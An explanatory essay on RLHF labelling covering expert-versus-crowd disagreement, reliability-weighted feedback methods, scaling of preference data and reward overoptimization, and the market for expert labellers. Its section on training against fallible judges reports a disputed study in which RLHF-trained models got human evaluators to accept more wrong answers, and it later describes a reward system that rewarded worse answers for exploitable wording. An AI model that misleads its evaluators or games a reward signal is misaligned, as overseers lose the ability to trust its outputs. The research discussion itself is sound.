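MultiPref, a public dataset, contains 10,461 comparisons between two models' answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Its creators assumed that people within each group would not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested that assumption and found that the two experts on a comparison gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, so an expert's label cannot simply be treated as the right answer.

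Jha then looked only at the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers were unanimous and the experts were too. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these, counting ties as verdicts. On 9.2%, the two groups chose opposite winners. Unanimous cases are likely to be easier than average, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. The dataset records preferences, not correct answers, so these figures show how much the choice of labellers matters but not whether the experts were right.

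A developer could easily overlook a difference of this size. When Jha ranked the six models in the dataset by how often they won, the experts' labels and the crowd's gave the same order. Most of the disagreements cancelled out, and switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by only about 2 percentage points. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would have an 86% chance of changing the order in a ranking of ten models, and would almost certainly change it in a ranking of twenty. Jha suspects that switching groups would also affect a reward model, because it learns from individual labels rather than the ranking, but did not test this.

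Generic labels may also be growing less useful as models improve. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey and position paper, concludes that automatic evaluators already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best human annotations can improve them further. If a reward model already detects the danger to the man's kidneys more often than the labellers do, training it on their labels could make it worse.

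### Training against fallible judges

A labeller's weaknesses could matter more after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that score well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models of about 7 billion parameters, small even at the time. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task, and 10 computing and engineering students judged the programs.

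The evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
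| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Researchers have often cited this as evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, ran it again and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The percentages in the table are therefore a record of what the original study reported, not a reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

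Even without the bugs, we would learn little about expertise from the experiment, because Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less skilled evaluators. Their readers mostly lacked time. They had three minutes to judge an argument about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, while the reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. For work like this, a developer might gain more by giving ordinary readers half an hour than by hiring professors of literature. Extra time would help less with the man's question, since someone who has never heard of the danger to the kidneys doesn't know what to look for.

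### Working out whom to trust

A developer who has both kinds of labeller would like to rely more on those who know the subject. Standard RLHF doesn't do this, because it treats all labels as if they came from one person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, give each teacher a reliability, β, that varies with what the teacher is judging. They put it into the usual formula for choices:

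P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the true values of options A and B. If A is better by 2 points, a teacher with a β of 1 picks it 88% of the time. A teacher with a β of 0.1 picks it 55% of the time, which is close to chance. A pharmacist would have a high β for questions about painkillers and a low one for questions about leases.

They tested the idea with four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different part of the task, on two simple control problems: balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. When the system picked a teacher at random for each comparison, it earned an average reward of 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the teacher with the highest β, it earned 756 for balancing and 890 for walking. The balancing results varied a lot between the five runs, but the improvement in walking is too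 large to be due to chance.

Some comparisons fell between the teachers' specialities, so none of them could judge these well. Such cases are common in practice. If a nurse gave the man ibuprofen in hospital and his family asks whether they can sue, a pharmacist can assess the harm and a lawyer can assess the liability, but perhaps nobody can confidently compare two complete answers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman had some success asking teachers to compare similar clips, which are more likely to fall within one teacher's speciality. In the hospital case, the developer could split each answer and send the medical part to a pharmacist and the legal part to a lawyer.

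With real people, the hardest step is estimating each teacher's β. The experiment left this step out because the researchers had programmed the teachers, and the system could look up each value. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes a related change to the Bradley-Terry formula that accounts for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

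Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability from the labels themselves. Their method is for supervised fine-tuning on questions with a fixed list of K possible answers. It assumes that the probability of seeing a particular label from an annotator is

P(label) = β · P_model(label) + (1 − β) / K

The annotator follows the model's prediction with probability β and otherwise guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and every annotator's β together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. The developer must record who gave each label but doesn't need to know who is reliable.

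Suppose a question has four options, and an annotator picks one to which the model currently gives a probability of 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the model towards that option at full strength. This formula reduces the pull to 64% of full strength if the annotator's β is 0.9, and to only 2% if β is 0.1, because the label is then probably a random guess.

On real labels from three datasets of Wikipedia comments and film reviews, the method beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. The largest gain was in detecting personal attacks when each comment had only one label, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. Majority voting is impossible with one label per comment, and with more labels it sometimes lowered accuracy. In detecting toxic comments, one model reached 70.8% after training on every label separately, 66.6% after training on the majority's choice and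 73.1% with REALM. These gains are probably larger than a typical developer would see, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference answers. On a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were all about equally good, the method made almost no difference.

One simulation tested REALM on annotators who share mistakes, using PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. One simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time. Because each question had only two options, those two usually gave the same wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed labels gave the largest model a score of 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. REALM raised the score to 76%, close to the 78% the model reached when trained on the correct answers.

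The method can't have identified the expert from the labels alone, because the labels fit the formula better if the model reproduces the majority's mistakes. The lowest possible loss is then about 0.45 per label, compared with 0.57 if the model matches the expert. A likely explanation is that the pretrained model already tended towards the right answers, so the expert's β rose before the other two labellers' labels could train the model to give wrong ones. The researchers' own check fits this explanation, as a smaller model scored about 41% when the β values could change only slowly and 66% when they could change faster.

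An outvoted expert's answer can therefore prevail if the model has already partly learned it, much as a few clinicians' examples were enough for Med-PaLM. If the model has learned the public's misconception instead, the same method could rate the expert as unreliable. A developer would need some outside check on the expert's reliability, such as test questions with known answers or a pharmacist's licence.

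REALM also gives each annotator one β for a whole dataset, so it can't represent a pharmacist who is excellent on painkillers but rusty on children's doses. It doesn't handle free-form answers, and it was tested only on models with up to 780 million parameters. It estimates reliability worst when there are two options, as on PIQA, where it gave the annotator who was right 90% of the time a β of just 0.28. Preference labels are usually choices between two options, so REALM may be difficult to adapt to RLHF.

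### When expertise is the wrong qualification

All these methods assume that a question has a right answer and that some people are better than others at finding it. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that annotators can play three roles, and that this assumption suits only one of them.

Annotators may act as an extension of the designers, judging each answer as the designers would if they had time. InstructGPT worked largely this way, since OpenAI screened labellers for agreement with its researchers. In this role, an annotator's independent opinion doesn't count, and the designers can overrule it. Annotators may instead provide evidence about something the designers don't know. This could be a fact, which calls for expertise, or a community's standards, which usually call for a representative sample of the community. Finally, annotators may have authority, like members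 of a small legislature. Their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers think it's wrong. Coyne thinks a group can have this authority only if it is random or representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decision.

One answer can raise questions of every kind. Applied to the man with the bad back, Coyne's scheme might divide the work as follows.

| Question about the answer | Best judge | Role |
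|---|---|---|
| Is ibuprofen safe with his other drugs? | Pharmacists | Evidence about a fact |
| Do patients understand the warning? | Patients | Evidence about a fact |
| Do older people find the wording insulting? | A sample of older people | Evidence about a community |
| Should the tone be chatty or formal? | The designers | Extension |
| Should a model give this kind of advice at all? | The designers or a representative panel | Extension or authority |

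Pharmacists are the best judges of only one of these questions. They may be poor judges of whether patients understand the warning, because they can't easily read it as someone who has never heard of a diuretic would. A patient's confusion is direct evidence that the answer has failed. Lay people are also better judges of what people find offensive, and of what they want from an assistant when no outside standard applies. Coyne adds that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A man who lives alone might notice that "ask someone to watch for confusion" is useless advice to him. Finding such harms depends more on having a varied group than a proportional one.

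Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own judges, instructions and way of combining answers. This costs more, and it leaves open how much each judgement should count when the pharmacist prefers the answer that patients find hardest to follow. Coyne accepts that difficulty but points out that collecting a single overall preference label settles the same conflict without anyone noticing.

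The most disputable part of the scheme is its handling of political controversy. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne grants that the question has a factual answer, but would leave the decision to representative public input because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A critic could object that this lets a panel vote to withhold a plain fact. Coyne says that an annotator's authority need not be unlimited, but doesn't say where the limit should fall in a case like this.

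The division also affects how a developer should treat disagreement. Weighting annotators by reliability makes sense for drug interactions. It is riskier for toxic comments, which Ghiasvand and colleagues included in their tests of REALM, because someone who often disagrees with the reference answers may be careless or may belong to a group that the comments target, and the method would reduce their influence in either case. Majority voting has a similar problem. If only 40% of labellers recognise that ibuprofen could damage the man's kidneys, the majority is wrong and the developer should find a pharmacist. But nobody has made a mistake when 40% of a representative sample find a joke offensive, so the developer should keep that figure instead of labelling the joke "not offensive".

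## Do more labels keep making models better?

Once a developer has found suitable judges, it must decide how many judgements to buy. Bai and colleagues made an early estimate of how much extra judgements help while building Anthropic's assistant. Their main dataset held about 140,000 comparisons, 96,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmfulness. They trained reward models of seven sizes on it, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested how often each model gave the higher score to the answer crowdworkers had preferred in comparisons not used for training. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. It followed a similar pattern as the models grew, although mixing the two kinds of comparison made both trends less regular.

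### What log-linear means for a budget

If accuracy is log-linear in the data, every doubling adds the same number of points:

accuracy = starting accuracy + gain per doubling × log₂(comparisons / starting number)

The gain from each doubling of the number of labels differs between datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that an earlier study found a gain of 1.1 points per doubling for comparisons of summaries, up to 65,000 comparisons. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 comparisons and a reward model that is right 65% of the time, and pays $1 for each comparison (the accuracy and the price are invented).

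| Comparisons | Accuracy | Cost of the latest 1.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65.0% | |
| 20,000 | 66.1% | $10,000 |
| 40,000 | 67.2% | $20,000 |
| 80,000 | 68.3% | $40,000 |
| 160,000 | 69.4% | $80,000 |
| 320,000 | 70.5% | $160,000 |

Each gain of the same size takes twice as many additional comparisons as the one before. A gain of ten points would take just over nine doublings, or about 5.5 million comparisons, if the trend continued that far.

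The same formula can be used to price better labels. If a pharmacist's labels produced a reward model 3.3 points more accurate than the same number of generic labels did, the developer would have to double the number of generic labels three times to match it. Each of the pharmacist's labels would then be worth eight generic ones, and if they cost more than eight times as much, the developer should buy more generic labels instead. This doesn't apply where most labellers share a mistake, because adding more generic labels wouldn't correct it.

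Accuracy here also means agreement with the labellers, which limits how high it can go, since no reward model can predict choices that people make almost at random. Extra labels may also help less as the assistant improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers had high scores. Such answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them.

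### Why extra labels may not help

The man with the bad back illustrates what else might go wrong. Labellers may prefer the answer that lets him take ibuprofen, so the labels themselves would be wrong. Or the labels may be right, but the reward model may have learned from them to score any long warning highly. Perhaps none of the training prompts mentions a diuretic, so the assistant is never trained on a case like his. Or the reward model might pick the correct warning out of sixteen candidates, but reinforcement learning fails to make the assistant write it. More labels of the same kind are a good way to fix the reward model in the second case, but would do little about the other three problems.

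### Limits in the labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. When they tested each reward model on more comparisons from its own dataset, extra data usually helped. Doubling the data helped most on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where the gain was 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. The larger models gained less from each doubling. Shen, Sharma and Qin also cite Meta's Llama 2 project, where accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons.

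The results were much less encouraging on RewardBench, a general test of reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety. A bigger sample from the same dataset often brought no improvement and sometimes made results worse. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues had collected, although HH-RLHF gave the best results on reasoning at every sample size. This suggests that a small dataset close to the task can beat one 14 times larger that is further from it. Shen, Sharma and Qin recommend that anyone releasing a new dataset report how much the full dataset improves on the first 10% to 25% of it.

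They also flipped labels at random to test how much careless labelling a reward model could tolerate. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. To see why the damage wasn't greater, suppose every labeller prefers the warning to the answer that permits ibuprofen. Flipping 30% of those labels still leaves the warning winning 70% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first, but with a gap of only 0.85 between the scores. Keeping only 79% of the best accuracy can still be a serious loss. A reward model whose best accuracy is 70% would then be right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

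Collecting more labels can average out random flips. Bai and colleagues saw some evidence of this. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, but slightly more often with the largest reward model trained on those crowdworkers' labels. Training had apparently averaged out some of the individual mistakes, but it did not remove the ones crowdworkers shared. On a set of test questions, the reward model strongly preferred a polished but wrong account of how US presidential elections work to an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues hadn't expected crowdworkers to check facts thoroughly, and noticed that the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

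*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's choices in labelling tasks often express no real preference. Someone who has never thought about whether medical advice should list emergency symptoms will still click on A or B when a task requires it. Developers usually attribute disagreement between labellers to noise or differences in taste, but the paper suggests that some of the labellers may have had no view at all. If so, collecting more labels would give a more precise measure of how people click when they have no opinion.

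Developers can get more from a fixed number of labels by choosing the comparisons carefully. If answer A has a 99% chance of beating answer B, the label carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an even contest. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) combines the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records, with a rule that favours the most informative pairs. On a limited budget, this method beat the usual practice of pairing answers at random.

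### Limits in the reward model

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on, and training an assistant against it then favours the answers it overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), measures how quickly this happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained for the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized assistants against the smaller models, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

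One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small reward model chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a remark about tornadoes full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and from 30,000 answers the small model picked one about potholes that the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Averaged over many questions, however, the gold model's score rises smoothly and then falls as the number of answers grows.

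For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits well:

true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The KL divergence is the average of log(p_now / p_start), the same log ratio that appears in the RLHF penalty, over the trained model's answers. A KL divergence of 20 over a 100-token answer means the trained model makes each token about 22% more likely, on average, than the original model did. The constant a reflects how much training helps at first, and b reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset that gain.

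The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − b · log d − b, so at the peak

log d = a/b − 1

and the reward there is b times d. If a is 1 and b is 0.40, the peak comes at a d of 4.48, or a KL divergence of about 20, with a reward of 1.79. Now suppose that more labels lower b to 0.35. The peak moves out to a d of 6.41, or a KL divergence of 41, and the reward rises to 2.24. The developer can train the model twice as far, by KL divergence, and end up with 25% more true reward.

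| d | KL divergence | True reward, fewer labels (b = 0.40) | True reward, more labels (b = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 2.18 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 | 1.56 |

These values of a and b are invented. Gao and colleagues found that more data gave higher true scores and less overoptimization, but a and b did not follow a clear pattern as the data increased. When they enlarged the reward model, a stayed about the same and b fell smoothly, as in the example.

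They also found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped, while training on 8,000 different ones made a clear difference. The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, so the threshold may be lower today.

A developer can't see the true reward during training, only the reward model's score, which keeps going up. To detect when the true reward peaked, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized an assistant against one while tracking the score from the other. The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples and then diverged. This check can reveal a quirk that one reward model picked up by accident, but not a mistake that labellers made in both halves.

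Labels on the assistant's latest answers may help more than additional labels on its earlier ones. Suppose the developer pauses training partway, collects comparisons of the latest answers, trains a new reward model and resumes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k such rounds would add b · d · log k to the true reward. In the example with fewer labels, covering a d of 4.48 in two rounds instead of one would raise the reward at that distance from 1.79 to 3.03. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. But Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week, using 22,000 new comparisons collected over five weeks, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the result. They also ran an experiment with the amount of data held constant, to separate the effect of newer data from that of more data.

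Some newer methods drop the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference labels, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the true reward.

In these experiments, "true" means what the gold model or GPT-4 prefers. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

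### A steeper price

Gao and colleagues left open exactly how the best achievable reward depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer:

gain in true reward ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from its starting point that the developer allows the model. The formula comes from treating training as a search for the best of many answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of 10 such answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so each tenfold increase adds less than the last. M limits the search because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and K limits it because a model that has to stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers.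 Buying more labels is therefore wasteful unless the developer also lets the model move further, and vice versa.

They tested the part of the formula that concerns labels by training models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of log M fitted the results closely, and far better than M or its square root. For the smallest model, they couldn't statistically distinguish its fit from that of log M, but for the two larger models it fitted significantly better when the labels contained no noise.

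If the formula is right, further gains require even more comparisons than a log-linear trend implies. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500. Under a log-linear trend, repeating that gain would take another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons. Under the formula of Aouad and colleagues, it would take about a 4,000-fold increase, to 1.2 billion. That estimate extrapolates far beyond their data. They collected 300 comparisons on each prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain may have come from the variety of prompts, and a developer who bought more comparisons on the same prompts might do worse than the formula predicts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels to future work.

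### Limits in the prompts and the training method

*Does RLHF Scale?*, by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), looks at the whole pipeline. They trained more than 20 models, with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters, on a mixture of chat, mathematics and programming. More data improved the reward model, judged by how well it picked the best of several answers, and new prompts helped more than extra answers to old prompts. Much of that improvement did not carry over to the assistant. Reinforcement learning with four answers per prompt raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3. Most of the progress came early in training, and after that the reward kept rising but more data added little to the test results.

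Hou and colleagues found that using the reward model to pick the best of several answers brought much larger gains than training the assistant on its scores. The reward model could therefore recognise better answers than the assistant learned to write, which suggests that the training method limited the gains. Sampling more answers per prompt during training helped, but the gains shrank after about four. Larger assistants also gained less from a reward model of fixed size, as Gao and colleagues had seen with their 6-billion-parameter model. The same set of labels may therefore help less as the models trained with it improve. Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF, as then practised, scales less well than pretraining.

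In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, added prompts on a much larger scale. They started with 1 million training prompts and collected 5 million more, but the extra prompts brought no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

Their reward system compared each new answer with a reference answer, and rated the model's answer as better for about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the reference, and contained patterns of wording that the system wrongly rewarded. They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, and had the model practise programming and mathematics first. These changes raised overall scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points on their automatic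 tests. In a human evaluation of the larger model (about 150 billion parameters), the score rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. Shen, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that good prompts are scarce. But they had ranked the prompts by how easily the model got a high score, so each larger share changed more than the quantity. It also added prompts on which the reward system was easier to fool. The extra prompts added no human labels, since the reward system scored the new answers automatically, so the experiment doesn't show that 5 million human judgements would have been useless.

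How long training kept improving scores depended heavily on how answers were rewarded. On tasks where answers were compared with references picked by a reward model, scores stopped improving after about 2,100 steps. On tasks where the references were known correct answers, scores improved until about step 2,800. On tasks where a program checked the answer, for example by running code, scores were still improving when training ended.

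### Fifteen million votes

The best evidence that more labels can keep making models better comes from unpaid votes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and paired answers that had received different numbers of votes. They trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the resulting 15 million or so comparisons, then tested whether the models could pick the better answer in 12 other collections.

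The results depended on the kind of test. As the data grew, all the models got steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the point. Six tests used questions with a definite right answer. The largest model improved on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smallest model improved on none. A developer who had tested only small models would have concluded that more data was useless for questions of this kind.

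One model trained on human votes seems to have learned last from the cases where voters preferred the shorter answer. Very early in training, it already picked the voters' preferred answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter answers then rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the longer ones stayed about the same. If a pharmacist's judgement matters most in unusual cases, such as a patient for whom the usual advice is wrong, a model may learn mainly the ordinary cases from most of a large dataset before it learns the unusual ones.

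On matters of opinion, more votes didn't improve models of any size. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum users and the people who labelled those tests prefer different things. They showed that a taste for long or heavily formatted answers explains part of the gap for two of the three test sets.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model further on ordinary preference datasets. The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the correct answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

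| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 7,000 after the forum votes | 800,000 comparisons | 800,000 after the forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 69.9 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Basic programming | 70.5 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| University-level subjects | 70.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.7 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

In mathematics, a reward model trained on 15 million votes plus 7,000 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on 800,000 comparisons alone. The two preference datasets differ in content as well as size, so the results are only roughly comparable. Performance was weakest in graduate-level science, the category closest to expertise, where a reward model trained on both the votes and the 800,000 comparisons was still wrong more than a third of the time.

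Votes by website users cost nothing to collect, but the supply of useful ones is limited. Wang and colleagues gathered as many comparisons as they could from Stack Exchange. Reddit and Quora have plenty more, but in a trial with 800,000 comparisons from each site, both produced worse reward models than Stack Exchange on all five benchmarks.

### Whose labels the studies used

None of these studies measured how the returns to specialists' labels change with volume.

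| Study | Where the judgements came from |
|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, chosen for how well they wrote |
| Shen, Sharma and Qin | Four public datasets, with labels from people or models |
| Gao and colleagues | A reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | A reward model |
| Hou and colleagues | Human preferences for chat, correct answers for mathematics and programming |
| Shen, Liu and colleagues | Reward models trained on human preferences, correct answers and programs |
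| Wang and colleagues | Votes by users of Stack Exchange |

The voters come closest to being experts, since people who answer and rate questions on a mathematics site often know some mathematics. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from that site alone, it predicted general human preferences as well as one trained on the whole of Stack Exchange. They describe one of their test sets, HelpSteer2, as labelled by experts, but its labellers were trained to follow detailed guidelines and weren't necessarily specialists in the subjects of the answers. Several of them judged each answer. Training on more votes didn't make the reward models better at predicting these labellers' choices, and differences in style don't seem to be the reason.

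Experts' labels would probably show diminishing returns too, because a pharmacist's ten-thousandth comparison is likely to resemble some of the earlier ones. We don't know whether doubling the number of expert labels would improve a model more than doubling the number of generic ones. If the returns are log-linear, though, it helps to spread expert work across fields. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons from pharmacists and 1,000 from tax lawyers, but for the same money could have had 5,000 from pharmacists and 6,000 from tax lawyers. The second split would give up one doubling in pharmacy and gain about two and a half in tax law.

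## Can enough experts be hired without losing quality?

Spreading expert work across fields helps only if a developer can find experts in all of them. OpenAI needed about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, and it didn't require any of them to have subject expertise. Data suppliers now recruit thousands of doctors, lawyers and biologists. They could run out of suitable people, or keep hiring and get worse labels.

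### From crowdwork to professional work

*You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, dates the move to expert labellers to about the start of 2025. People in the industry worried that progress had levelled off. Chatbots trained on ordinary gradings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Nobody had a test like that for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write detailed rubrics. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 generalist "tutors". xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

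Making a comparison for an early reward model took seconds, but some of the new tasks take hours. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who belongs to a team of 40 that writes tasks from fictional cases. In one task, the model has to write the social history of a pupil with special educational needs from interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and Kozak believes the project employs hundreds of people.

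Kozak works through Mercor, which began in 2023 as a site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Brendan Foody, its chief executive, says it made $250 million in gross sales in its latest month and has more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The same article gives valuations for Mercor's two best-known rivals. Scale AI was worth about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and Forbes puts Surge AI at about $24 billion. An analyst at the data company PitchBook told Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, that the whole industry was worth at least $17 billion.

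The suppliers' headcounts depend heavily on whom they count. Mercor claims more than 5 million "domain experts" on its website. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on Foody's interview with the magazine Fast Company, reports him saying that the network has over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists. Fewer still are working. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day.

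The last two figures give a rough idea of how much work gets done. At $111 an hour, the average that Mercor advertises, $4 million a day pays for about 36,000 hours of work a day. That is 8.4 hours a week for each contractor, or the equivalent of 6,300 full-time jobs. Some contractors earn far less than $111, so the real number of full-time equivalents must be higher, but even at $21 an hour it would be only about 33,000. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge says it has hundreds of thousands of workers. But a degree in history doesn't qualify someone to grade an answer about ibuprofen, and neither number shows how many people work in a given week.

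### What experts earn

Pay varies by profession. Dagens PS reports the ranges below, which come from Mercor's advertisements and Mercor's summary of salary data for the wider industry.

| Kind of work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors on Mercor | $110 to $250 |
| Finance experts on Mercor | $60 to $180 |
| Lawyers on Mercor | $60 to $150 |
| All experts on Mercor, average | $111 |
| All AI trainers, average | $31 |
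| Simple tasks | $12 to $25 |

Foody gave Fast Company a slightly higher average for Mercor, about $125. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that offers of $100 an hour or more were still common in late November 2026. The headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) suggests that a few specialists earn far more. Advertised rates can be misleading. Dagens PS relays a report that one company promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, while some workers said they had earned as little as €3.

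In the earlier example of majority voting, an expert was the better buy at anything less than about 40 times a layperson's price per label. At these prices, an expert costs 3.6 times as much per hour as a layperson ($111 against $31), and about nine times as much as the cheapest simple work ($12). The expert may also spend longer on each answer. A pharmacist who takes ten times as long as a layperson paid $31 an hour costs 36 times as much per label, which is still just under 40. Counting the mistakes that most laypeople share would favour the expert further.

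### Is there a shortage?

Foody told Fast Company that AI laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has also argued that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026). Neither statement is independent evidence, because he sells that knowledge and made the second argument while announcing an investment. Mercor's sales have grown fast, however.

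Some pay has fallen, although a general shortage on that scale should push it up. In November 2025, Mercor closed a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak and invited them to do very similar work for $16 an hour instead of $21. According to Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, Mercor explained in an email that the rate was lower because the work would be steadier and the limit on hours higher. In October 2026, a communications expert told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that the workforce on her project for a leading AI laboratory had tripled. She said tasks disappeared within seconds, and her hours fell from 20 a week to 3 over her last two weeks.

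Foody could still be right about some specialities, because far fewer people can do a dermatologist's work than the video tagging in the Meta project. A figure for demand also means little without a price, since a laboratory that would take four times as many doctors at $150 an hour might not want them at $400.

### The cost of 100,000 gradings

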